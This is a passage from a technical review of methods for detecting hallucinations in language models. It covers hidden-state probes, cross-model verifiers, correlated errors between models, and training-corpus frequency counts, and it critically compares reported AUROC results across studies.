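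Probes that judge whole responses do much better. The paper cites an AUROC of about 0.87 from *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from whether a test scores individual tokens or whole responses. The paper also cites Snel and Oh's finding that, on RAGTruth, entropy detects the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC near 0.8 but is close to chance on the tokens after it. The median hallucinated passage is five tokens long, so a detector that scores 0.8 on the first token and 0.5 on the other four has a token-level AUROC of (0.8 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.56, which is in the range of the probes above. A response-level detector needs only one high-scoring token to flag the whole answer. Obeso and colleagues likewise score each entity by its highest-scoring token and exclude the words between entities.

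Response-level probes can also use cues, such as question difficulty, that can't distinguish a wrong word from the right words around it, and they can average over many tokens to reduce noise. The word-level probes had a harder statistical task, since each hidden-state input had 16,384 numbers and only 5.6% of the words in the benchmark were hallucinated.

The level at which an external prior is tested therefore matters a great deal. A source document could help a detector a lot in locating wrong words but much less in judging the whole response.

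### Training a probe to predict an outside check

An outside check can also supply the training labels for a probe. The probe learns to predict the check's result from hidden states alone, so the user no longer needs to run the check on new answers. Obeso and colleagues used this method, called distillation, with web searches as the outside check.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to label the answers. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about short passages from SQuAD v2, some of which have no answer in the passage, and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged whether the passage supported each answer. Five types of probe were trained to predict these verdicts from LLaMA's hidden states and tested on 5,000 other answers. A small network that used only the average hidden state reached an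 AUROC of 0.744. The best probe, which looked for patterns within and across layers, reached 0.858. The probes added less than 7 milliseconds to the roughly 4.3 seconds it took to generate an answer.

If a probe could reproduce the judge's verdicts perfectly, the judge would add no information to the hidden states. A score of 0.858 leaves some verdicts unpredicted, and whether those verdicts are useful depends on which is right when the probe and judge disagree. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 answers. Following the judge on the other ten would correct ten mistakes if the judge is right about them, but introduce ten if it is wrong. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured agreement with the judge, not correctness, so their results can't distinguish these cases. That would require answers marked by people and a comparison of the probe's score with and without the judge's verdict.

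A failure to distil a check is also hard to interpret, because the hidden states may lack the information, the labels may be noisy, or the probe may be too simple. For example, the rise from 0.744 to 0.858 came entirely from better probes on the same hidden states.

It also matters what evidence the check uses. Mistral was given the same passage as LLaMA, so it had no additional evidence. A web search can find facts that were never in a model's training data, and no probe can recover those facts from hidden states. Yet Obeso and colleagues' linear probes predicted the search-based labels with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87 on long answers. Much of what a search reveals about fabricated entities can therefore be predicted without searching, and a live search would add the most in the remaining cases.

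### A theoretical limit on learning without labelled errors

All these probes learned from examples of both right and wrong answers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, detectors usually can't succeed without examples of wrong answers.

In this setting, a "world" is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds but no indication of which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the model can produce anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its verdicts are correct.

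They prove that a detector can succeed for a given list of worlds if and only if a learner could work out from the same examples which world is real. One direction is simple, because someone who knows the real world can check the model's statements against it. For the other, they use the detector to test each possible world as if it were a model's output. The true statements rule out worlds that omit one of them, and the detector rules out worlds that contain something false. Gold and Angluin had already shown that identifying the real world from such examples is impossible for most lists.

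A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown number. The model can produce all of them. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 again and again until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. It must eventually do so, because statement 1 might be the only true one. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the same thing happens, then statement 3, and so on. If this never stops, every statement turns out to be true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has made the wrong guess infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of each whole number as their example, but that case is solvable, since the detector can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

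If every statement eventually appears with a label of true or false, however, a detector can succeed for any list of worlds. It only has to wait for a statement labelled false that the model can produce.

This result has little bearing on practical detectors. The successful detector in the proof does not generalise, since it relies on eventually seeing a label for every statement, and the theorem doesn't indicate how many labels a probe needs. The detector also has to decide whether a model can ever produce a falsehood, while a probe estimates whether a particular answer is wrong. A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 is useful even though it makes many mistakes. The setting has no prompts, hidden states or error rates, so the theorem does not limit what a probe can achieve. It also doesn't show that label-free priors are useless, because the detectors it rules out receive only true statements and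 the model's outputs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether noisy labels, or feedback other than explicit labels, would be enough.

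## Does a second model add information?

A second model can help detect errors in two ways. It may have learned answers that the answering model hasn't, or it may be no more accurate overall but make its mistakes on different questions. How much it adds depends on what the detector already uses. It is fairly easy to improve on the answering model's uncertainty about its own tokens, but much harder to improve on a probe of its hidden states.

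### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana compute two signals from the probabilities that the verifier produces as it reads the first model's answer. The first, cross-model perplexity, measures how improbable the verifier finds the answer:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the verifier assigns to token t given the question and the earlier tokens. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.02, their product is 0.008, the cube root of that is 0.2, and the perplexity is 5. If the last token's probability were 0.54 instead, the product would be 0.216 and the perplexity would be only 1.67.

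The second signal, cross-model entropy, is the entropy of the verifier's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the answer. It measures how uncertain the verifier is at each position, regardless of which token the answer contains there. The two answers above differ only in their last token, so the verifier's probabilities at all three positions are the same for both, and both answers have the same cross-model entropy. When the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, cross-model entropy can show that the verifier is uncertain about the question, but it doesn't depend on the letter chosen.

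Gorbett and Jana paired up seven open models that have 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator, the model that wrote the answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a supporting passage, and GSM8K has school math problems. The table shows mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs.

| Test | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
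|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity beat the generator's entropy most clearly on MMLU, in 12 of 15 pairs. On TriviaQA without a passage, the generator's entropy did best, scoring 0.779 against 0.750 for cross-model perplexity. Obeso and colleagues also found that entropy worked well on trivia questions, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact often spreads its probability over several candidate answers.

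The worst result came from using Qwen2.5-7B to check Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions that included a passage. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, so Qwen tended to assign higher perplexity to the right answers than to the wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. The two models are almost equally accurate on this test (64% and 65%), and Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal fails when the verifier shares the generator's failures.

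Gorbett and Jana's tables suggest another possible cause: unusual wording may have made some correct answers look improbable, a weakness of perplexity that they acknowledge. Mistral's own perplexity ranked its answers even further backwards, at 0.30. OLMo-7B had a similar problem on the same test. Qwen's perplexity on OLMo's answers scored 0.466, but checking whether Qwen gave the same answer scored 0.849. Qwen can't have shared most of OLMo's errors, or that check would have failed too.

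Comparing the two models' answers often works better than cross-model perplexity, but it takes more compute because the verifier has to generate its own answer token by token. Among pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, answer agreement scored 0.756 on MMLU, barely above cross-model perplexity at 0.749. On GSM8K it scored 0.898, against 0.623 for perplexity. Two models that both get a calculation wrong rarely arrive at the same number, so disagreement exposes almost every error, and a verifier that solves 90% of the problems seldom contradicts a right answer. MMLU questions have only four options, so two wrong models can easily choose the same one. Asking the verifier whether the answer is correct needs no long generation, but it scored close to chance on MMLU and TriviaQA and only 0.603 on GSM8K.

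A more accurate verifier didn't always give a better signal. On MMLU, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity was almost unrelated to the gap in accuracy between the two models (a correlation of 0.12). On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, and the average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident errors on exam questions, whereas a trivia question requires a verifier that has the fact the first model lacks. These correlations are rough because each test had about a dozen pairs, and the same few models recurred in them.

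### Which errors surprise the verifier?

Each of these AUROCs measures one signal alone. The verifier's lead on MMLU implies that it adds some information, because no signal computed only from the generator's entropy could rank answers better than the best use of that entropy. But the scores don't show how well the two signals would rank answers together, and the verifier could still add information on TriviaQA despite its lower score there.

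The most direct evidence comes from sorting the answers by which model was wrong. With OLMo-7B answering MMLU questions and Llama-3-8B verifying, mean cross-model perplexity was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right. It was nine times the average of the other three cases, including the one where both were wrong. OLMo's own entropy hardly varied across the four cases. Cross-model perplexity therefore revealed errors that OLMo's entropy did not, provided that Llama was right.

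The pattern was weaker on GSM8K, where cross-model perplexity rose threefold and the generator's entropy rose 1.4-fold. These ratios also exaggerate how many errors a detector would catch, because perplexity has no upper limit, so a few very improbable answers can dominate the mean. In one TriviaQA pair, mean perplexity was about 46,000 when only the generator was wrong, but it was 97 even when both models were right.

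### Adding other models to self-consistency

Agreement among a model's own samples is a stronger baseline than token entropy, and scored higher on all four of Gorbett and Jana's tests. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested what other models add to this baseline. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation and summarisation.

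Their internal signal is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning among a model's own samples. Their total signal is 1 minus the average similarity between those samples and samples from all five models. The total minus the internal signal is the cross-model gap, which they call epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model might give consistent answers that differ from the other models', so that its samples have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the whole group's. Its internal signal is then 0.05, its total signal is 0.60 and the gap is 0.55.

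Adding the gap back to the internal signal gives the total, so the combination has fixed weights. The model's own samples supply one fifth of the comparison, and the other four models supply the rest. The combination needs no labels, but the weights may not suit every model.

Both methods used ten samples, either all from one model or two from each of five. Across the pooled models and tasks, AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. The gap's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the internal signal. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the internal signal scored 0.811 and the gap only 0.668, but together they reached 0.900.

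Some of the largest gains in AUROC are the least certain. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, and the models were right on at least 91% of the translation prompts and 93% of those in CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The reported gains of 0.13 and 0.14 on these tasks therefore depend on three to nine wrong answers per model. The evidence is better for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers. AUROC rose there by 0.15 on average.

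Hamidieh and colleagues also tested for added information more directly by comparing right and wrong answers with similar internal scores. Among the third of answers with the most consistent samples, wrong answers had a larger cross-model gap than right ones. The difference persisted among the most consistent 5% but faded as samples became less consistent. Systems that call a verifier only when the first model seems uncertain can therefore miss these errors.

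The combination did worse than the internal signal in 8 of the 50 pairings of model and task. Five involved Llama-3.1-8B, whose AUROC on one set of search questions, NQ-open, fell from 0.808 to 0.713. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models can make a detector for a stronger model less accurate. Tasks with many acceptable answers are also difficult, because two good summaries may differ as much as a good one and a bad one. The gap worked best where the models got the same questions right and gave similar correct answers.

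The other models didn't have to be stronger to help. On TriviaQA, comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a group of 7-to-9-billion-parameter models detected its errors better than its self-consistency did, and a single model less than half the size of Mistral-7B did the same for Mistral-7B. Copies of a model with random noise added to their weights gave smaller gains than models from different families. Both results suggest that other models help partly because they are independent, not only because they are accurate.

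### Self-consistent errors

A model repeats self-consistent errors in every sample, so checking the model against itself cannot detect them. Tan and colleagues find these errors by counting two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other.

They counted these errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger.

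Tan and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of the two kinds to compare how hard each is to detect. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Asking Llama whether its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
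| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| Llama's probe and a verifier's probe | 0.866 | 0.941 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors, and this held for the other three answering models and for TriviaQA. Semantic entropy's performance dropped the most. It groups a model's samples by meaning and measures the spread across the groups, but self-consistent errors have almost no spread by definition. Some correct answers do vary, so semantic entropy can rate them as more likely to be wrong than the errors.

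The last row is the cross-model probe. A verifier, here Qwen2.5-14B, reads the question and Llama's answer, and a second probe predicts correctness from the verifier's hidden states. The final score is

(1 − λ) · (own probe's score) + λ · (verifier probe's score)

where λ is the weight that works best on validation data. Fusion raised AUROC on Llama's self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866, so the verifier added usable information to a hidden-state probe as well as to cheaper baselines.

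Across the four answering models and two question sets, fusion raised AUROC by an average of 0.057 on self-consistent errors and 0.028 on inconsistent ones. The original probe left more room for improvement on self-consistent errors. Fusion corrected a similar share of the wrong-right pairs that the probe had misranked, about 30% for self-consistent errors and 32% for inconsistent ones, so the larger AUROC gain doesn't mean that verifiers are especially good at detecting self-consistent errors.

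Both probes need labelled answers for training, but those answers can come from a different question set than the one used for testing. When Tan and colleagues trained the probes on SciQ and tested them on TriviaQA, or the reverse, fusion still raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by an average of 0.079.

Tan and colleagues' comparison lacks an important control, a second probe on the answering model itself. Miyazato and colleagues gained 0.043 in one test by combining detectors that read different parts of a single model. Tan and colleagues' gain of 0.074 for Llama is larger, but the data differ, so it isn't clear how much of it required an outside model. Tan and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for their gains.

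### Swapping the verifier

The best evidence on what makes a verifier useful comes from Tan and colleagues, who changed the verifier while keeping the answers fixed. They used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the SciQ questions, again with only self-consistent errors. Qwen's own probe scored 0.8250 in every comparison.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Weight λ | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8129 | 0.25 | 0.8357 |
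| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8125 | 0.50 | 0.8453 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8740 | 0.85 | 0.8794 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8689 | 1.00 | 0.8689 |

Comparing the two small verifiers parallels the simulations that varied overlap. Llama adds more than Qwen despite being no better alone, presumably because its assessment overlaps less with that of another Qwen model. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier for the same answers and reached a fused score of 0.8399. The fused score with Llama was slightly higher, although Llama has less than a quarter of the parameters.

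The large verifiers add more, but mostly by replacing the answering model's probe rather than complementing it. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1.00, so the fused detector did not use the answering model's probe at all. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.0054 from fusion. A user who can run either model gets nearly all of the benefit from the verifier alone.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tested whether a smaller model's hidden states could detect hallucinations better than those of the model that wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi trained classifiers on hidden states from either Mistral-7B or the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to find the first token of each hallucinated passage in Mistral's text. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUROC. Random guessing would score 0.005.

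SmolLM2's hidden states did better than Mistral's with three of the five types of classifier, and Mistral's did better with the two simplest. The best score was 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral. The test set contained only 57 of these starting tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier once, so they describe the result as preliminary.

The choice of layers makes the comparison even less certain. Gupta and Buscaldi selected layers that seemed most sensitive to hallucination, but in a later check on SmolLM2's own text, randomly chosen layers raised one classifier's score from 0.330 to 0.380. That change is about as large as the differences between SmolLM2 and Mistral. Their study shows that a small outside model can compete with self-detection, but it doesn't measure whether a second model adds information, because they never combined the two models' hidden states.

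### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose again that a model gives 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong. A verifier answers the same questions, and the detector flags every answer that differs from the verifier's. The table compares three invented verifiers.

| Verifier | Its own errors | Same wrong answer as the first model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
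| Knows more | 100 | 100 | 200 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 0.83 |
| Errs differently | 300 | 45 | 255 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 0.78 |
| Errs alike | 300 | 240 | 60 of 300 | 60 of 700 | 0.56 |

The first verifier is the best of the three because it makes so few mistakes, even though the model also makes every one of them. The second is no more accurate than the model it checks, but it catches 85% of the model's errors while raising many false alarms. The third is as accurate as the second but nearly useless, because it usually makes the same mistakes as the model.

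Real models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

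Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and found that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, strengthens it.

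Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake, and this happens most often with accurate models. The questions that strong models still miss may also have unusually tempting wrong options.

Newer models' errors also overlap strongly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The correlation was only slightly lower between model families than within them (0.459 against 0.528 on the mixture, and 0.380 against 0.402 on MMLU-Pro).

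Chen then expanded the pool to 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, so even when the correlation between pairs is low, there can be questions that every model gets wrong. Voting among these models could not produce the right answer to such a question, but a verifier could still flag an error by giving a different wrong answer.

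Specialised questions can produce even more agreement on errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. An unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation would remain even if the models reasoned differently.

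These trends make it harder to choose a verifier as models improve. Self-consistent errors become a larger fraction of the remaining errors, which increases the need for an outside check, but models of similar strength are more likely to make the same self-consistent errors.

### Knowing more or erring differently?

Tan and colleagues chose an outside verifier partly because Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. That low overlap could mean the two models err differently, but the larger model may simply have answered most of those questions correctly.

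Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two explanations. Their setting is slightly different, since both models judge fixed claims that neither of them wrote. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

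The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both then accept 4.0% + 5.8% = 9.8% of false claims. If the second model still accepted 20% of false claims but ρ were 0.26, the overlap would fall to 8.2%. If it accepted only 10% and ρ stayed at 0.36, the overlap would fall to 6.3%.

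The two values of ρ are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families, using one type of hidden-state probe. They compared 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. Choosing a second model from another family reduced shared acceptance of false claims only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but shared acceptance was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families. Shared acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so a model's family is a poor guide to how well it will check another model.

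Reading hidden states with probes didn't make the models' errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no judgements, adjusted to accept the same number of claims. Probes lowered shared acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%, but nearly all the improvement came from greater accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for the models' own judgements. With the first type of probe, disagreement between two models revealed only about 43% of the more accurate probe's errors.

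These figures use only each probe's yes-or-no output, but a detector can also use the probe's confidence. Gorbett and colleagues therefore took the claims that both probes accepted and trained a classifier on both models' hidden states to find the false ones. Its AUROC was 0.824, which was 0.06 higher than that of a classifier using only the weaker model but 0.012 lower than that of one using only the better model.

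This matches the result for Qwen2.5-72B in the verifier swap, where a weak reader added little to a strong one. It doesn't contradict the result for Llama-3.2-3B, because Gorbett and colleagues looked only at claims that both probes misclassified, which excludes every case where the second model would have helped by disagreeing.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is therefore the minimum rate of shared errors. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could certify that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect a shared error when both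 models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Choosing a verifier may not require labels either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare how two models respond to the same 100 open-ended prompts. They use an ordinary compression program to compress the two models' responses separately and then together, since texts with a similar structure take up less space when combined. They then repeat the calculation on scrambled text to remove the part of the result that text length and character frequencies would predict.

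Among 38 models, pairs that this measure rated as more different were less likely to share wrong answers on each of ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in meaning, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain this modest tendency to err differently. Groups of five models chosen using the measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou tested voting, not error detection, but their measure could help narrow down a list of verifiers before anyone uses labelled answers to compare them.

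## Do training-corpus counts and retrieved text add information?

Models from different companies often get the same questions wrong, probably in part because they were trained on largely the same web pages. A detector can check text directly instead of relying on another model, either by counting how often a name or phrase occurs in the training corpus or by searching for a passage and checking whether it supports the answer.

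### Why rare facts lead to errors

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in a trivia question and its correct answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of questions with about 10,000.

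On a second question set, people given the relevant text did best on the rarest facts, so questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that how often a fact appears in the training data itself affects accuracy.

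Their count isn't label-free, because it pairs the entities in the question with the correct answer. Without labels, a detector can count the question entities alone or pair them with the model's own answer. Counts of the question entity alone did correlate with accuracy, but not among questions where that entity and the correct answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous person may appear in many documents, few of which mention their birthplace.

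Popularity may also predict errors less well for some newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by how many statements the public database Wikidata holds about them. From the least to the most popular group, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that were correct rose from 0.51 to 0.63, but GPT-5.4's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The share of known facts that GPT-5.4 recalled rose more, from 0.24 to 0.39. GPT-5.4 mostly omitted facts about obscure entities instead of getting more of them wrong, and an error detector cannot flag omissions.

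### Do internal features already reflect frequency?

A training-corpus count may repeat information already in a model's token probabilities, because the model learns those probabilities from the same corpus. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared Wikipedia page views with the log-probabilities that 22 models gave to entity names. The average rank correlation was 0.70, which is strong, but a count could still add information.

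Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the 7.4-trillion-token training corpus of two OLMo models, which the developers publish in full. They then asked each model which of two entities was more popular and turned its answers into a ranking. The rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

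Among the rarest entities, the correlations dropped to 0.28 and 0.31, and the correlation between page views and training counts was only 0.10. Some of this drop is expected because correlations shrink when a group covers a narrow range of counts. Even so, page views are a poor substitute for corpus counts among rare entities, where counts would be most useful to a detector.

Hidden states may reveal more about frequency than token probabilities do. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a band and its lead singer. For each relation, they measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's step from the subject's hidden state to the answer. From these measurements, they predicted how often the answer's name occurred in the training corpus, and about 70%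 of their predictions were within a factor of ten. Predictions from log-probabilities and accuracy alone were slightly better than always guessing the average.

Counts of how often a single name appears could therefore improve a log-probability detector and still add nothing to a hidden-state probe. Counts of two names occurring together may be less redundant, since Merullo and colleagues' method predicted them barely better than guessing the average would. But hidden states may still contain this information, and another method might extract it.

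Popularity also looks weaker than a probe when each is used alone. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), probes on an entity's hidden states predicted how accurately a model would answer questions about that entity, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.68, while popularity reached at most 0.32. This comparison doesn't show what popularity would add to the probe.

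### The lexical coverage study

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether corpus counts improve a detector based on log-probability. They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because their 1.3-trillion-token training corpus is public.

To count phrases quickly, they built a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a binary search can find the first and last, and the count is the number of entries from the first to the last. Each search takes only about 40 steps, even with 1.3 trillion positions.

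For each question, they averaged the counts of all sequences of one to five tokens and also counted key phrases GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they used sequences of one or two tokens and the whole answer. In a second version, they replaced the raw counts with n-gram scores, which measure how often each token follows the ones before it in the corpus.

The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly. The table shows test accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. The threshold is a single cut-off on the answer's log-probability. The trees are decision trees of depth 3, which classify an answer using up to three yes-or-no tests on its features.

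| Test set | Threshold | Tree, log-probability | Tree with raw counts | Tree with n-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.772 ± 0.025 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.552 ± 0.141 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.712 ± 0.008 |

Raw counts raised the tree's accuracy by 0.008 on TriviaQA, 0.139 on NQ-Open and 0.016 on CoQA. The trees with counts also received the question's log-probability, an internal feature. That feature probably doesn't explain the gains, because the trees with n-gram scores received it too and did no better than the answer's log-probability alone.

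The large gain on NQ-Open, 0.139, is partly due to a weak baseline. The tree that used only log-probability did worse than a single threshold, and the gain over that threshold is 0.085. Zhang and colleagues' NQ-Open accuracies are consistent with test sets of just 33 answers, so 0.085 amounts to about three answers per test set. A small neural network with the same counts reached an accuracy of only 0.588, lower than the threshold's.

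Some of the improvement may come from catching answers that repeat part of the prompt, which has nothing to do with knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, a tree isolated 57 wrong answers by their two-token score. In all three examples they print from this group, the model had only repeated the marker that introduces each question in the prompt. This string always has the same score, so a tree can easily pick it out. A rule that looks for the marker would catch these answers without a corpus.

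At least part of the NQ-Open gain is real, however. When Zhang and colleagues accepted answers that partly overlapped with the reference, raw counts raised the tree's accuracy from 0.501 to 0.610, with standard deviations below 0.05. Log-probability was no better than chance in this test, so the gain is over a very weak baseline.

CoQA questions are about a supplied passage, and the answer is usually a short phrase from it. The frequency of the whole answer in the corpus was a strong predictor of correctness under exact matching, but a noticeably weaker one under the looser criterion. Answer length could explain this, since short phrases occur more often and are also more likely to match a reference exactly.

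Zhang and colleagues conclude that counts are weak predictors alone but complement log-probability, and their results support a small gain from adding counts to log-probability. Their baseline didn't include hidden states, so the study can't show whether counts would improve a probe of those states. Merullo and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would.

### Counting the question and answer together

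Counting the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer gives larger gains. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and made this count in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of answers that each detector classified correctly, averaged over the models.

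| Signal | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 |
| Co-occurrence count | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 |
| Both | 89.5 | 88.4 | 69.9 |

Ni and colleagues also ran an equal-capacity control. The same small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.840 with token probability alone and 0.877 with the count added, so the gain didn't come from a more flexible classifier. When they trained on one kind of question and tested on another, the count raised AUROC by less, from 0.828 to 0.845.

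Counting only how often the answer appears would work much less well, because models that don't know a fact often name someone famous. In roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one. Fame has less effect on the pair count, which includes only documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For films, ChatGPT's correct answers appeared alongside the film in a median of nine documents, compared with two for its wrong answers.

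The pair count may work partly because it is a crude lookup. A film's Wikipedia page normally names its director, so a count above zero may mean that the answer matches the page. For basketball players and their birthplaces, the median counts were only three documents for right answers and one for wrong ones, a small difference. If this explanation is right, some of the count's success comes from Wikipedia's contents rather than from what the model saw in training.

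Ni and colleagues also asked the models to estimate these popularity statistics themselves. The estimates raised average accuracy from 77.1% to 79.0%, while the real statistics raised it to 83.7%, so asking the models recovered less than a third of the gain. Hidden states might provide the rest, but Ni and colleagues left them out because they were studying users who see only token probabilities.

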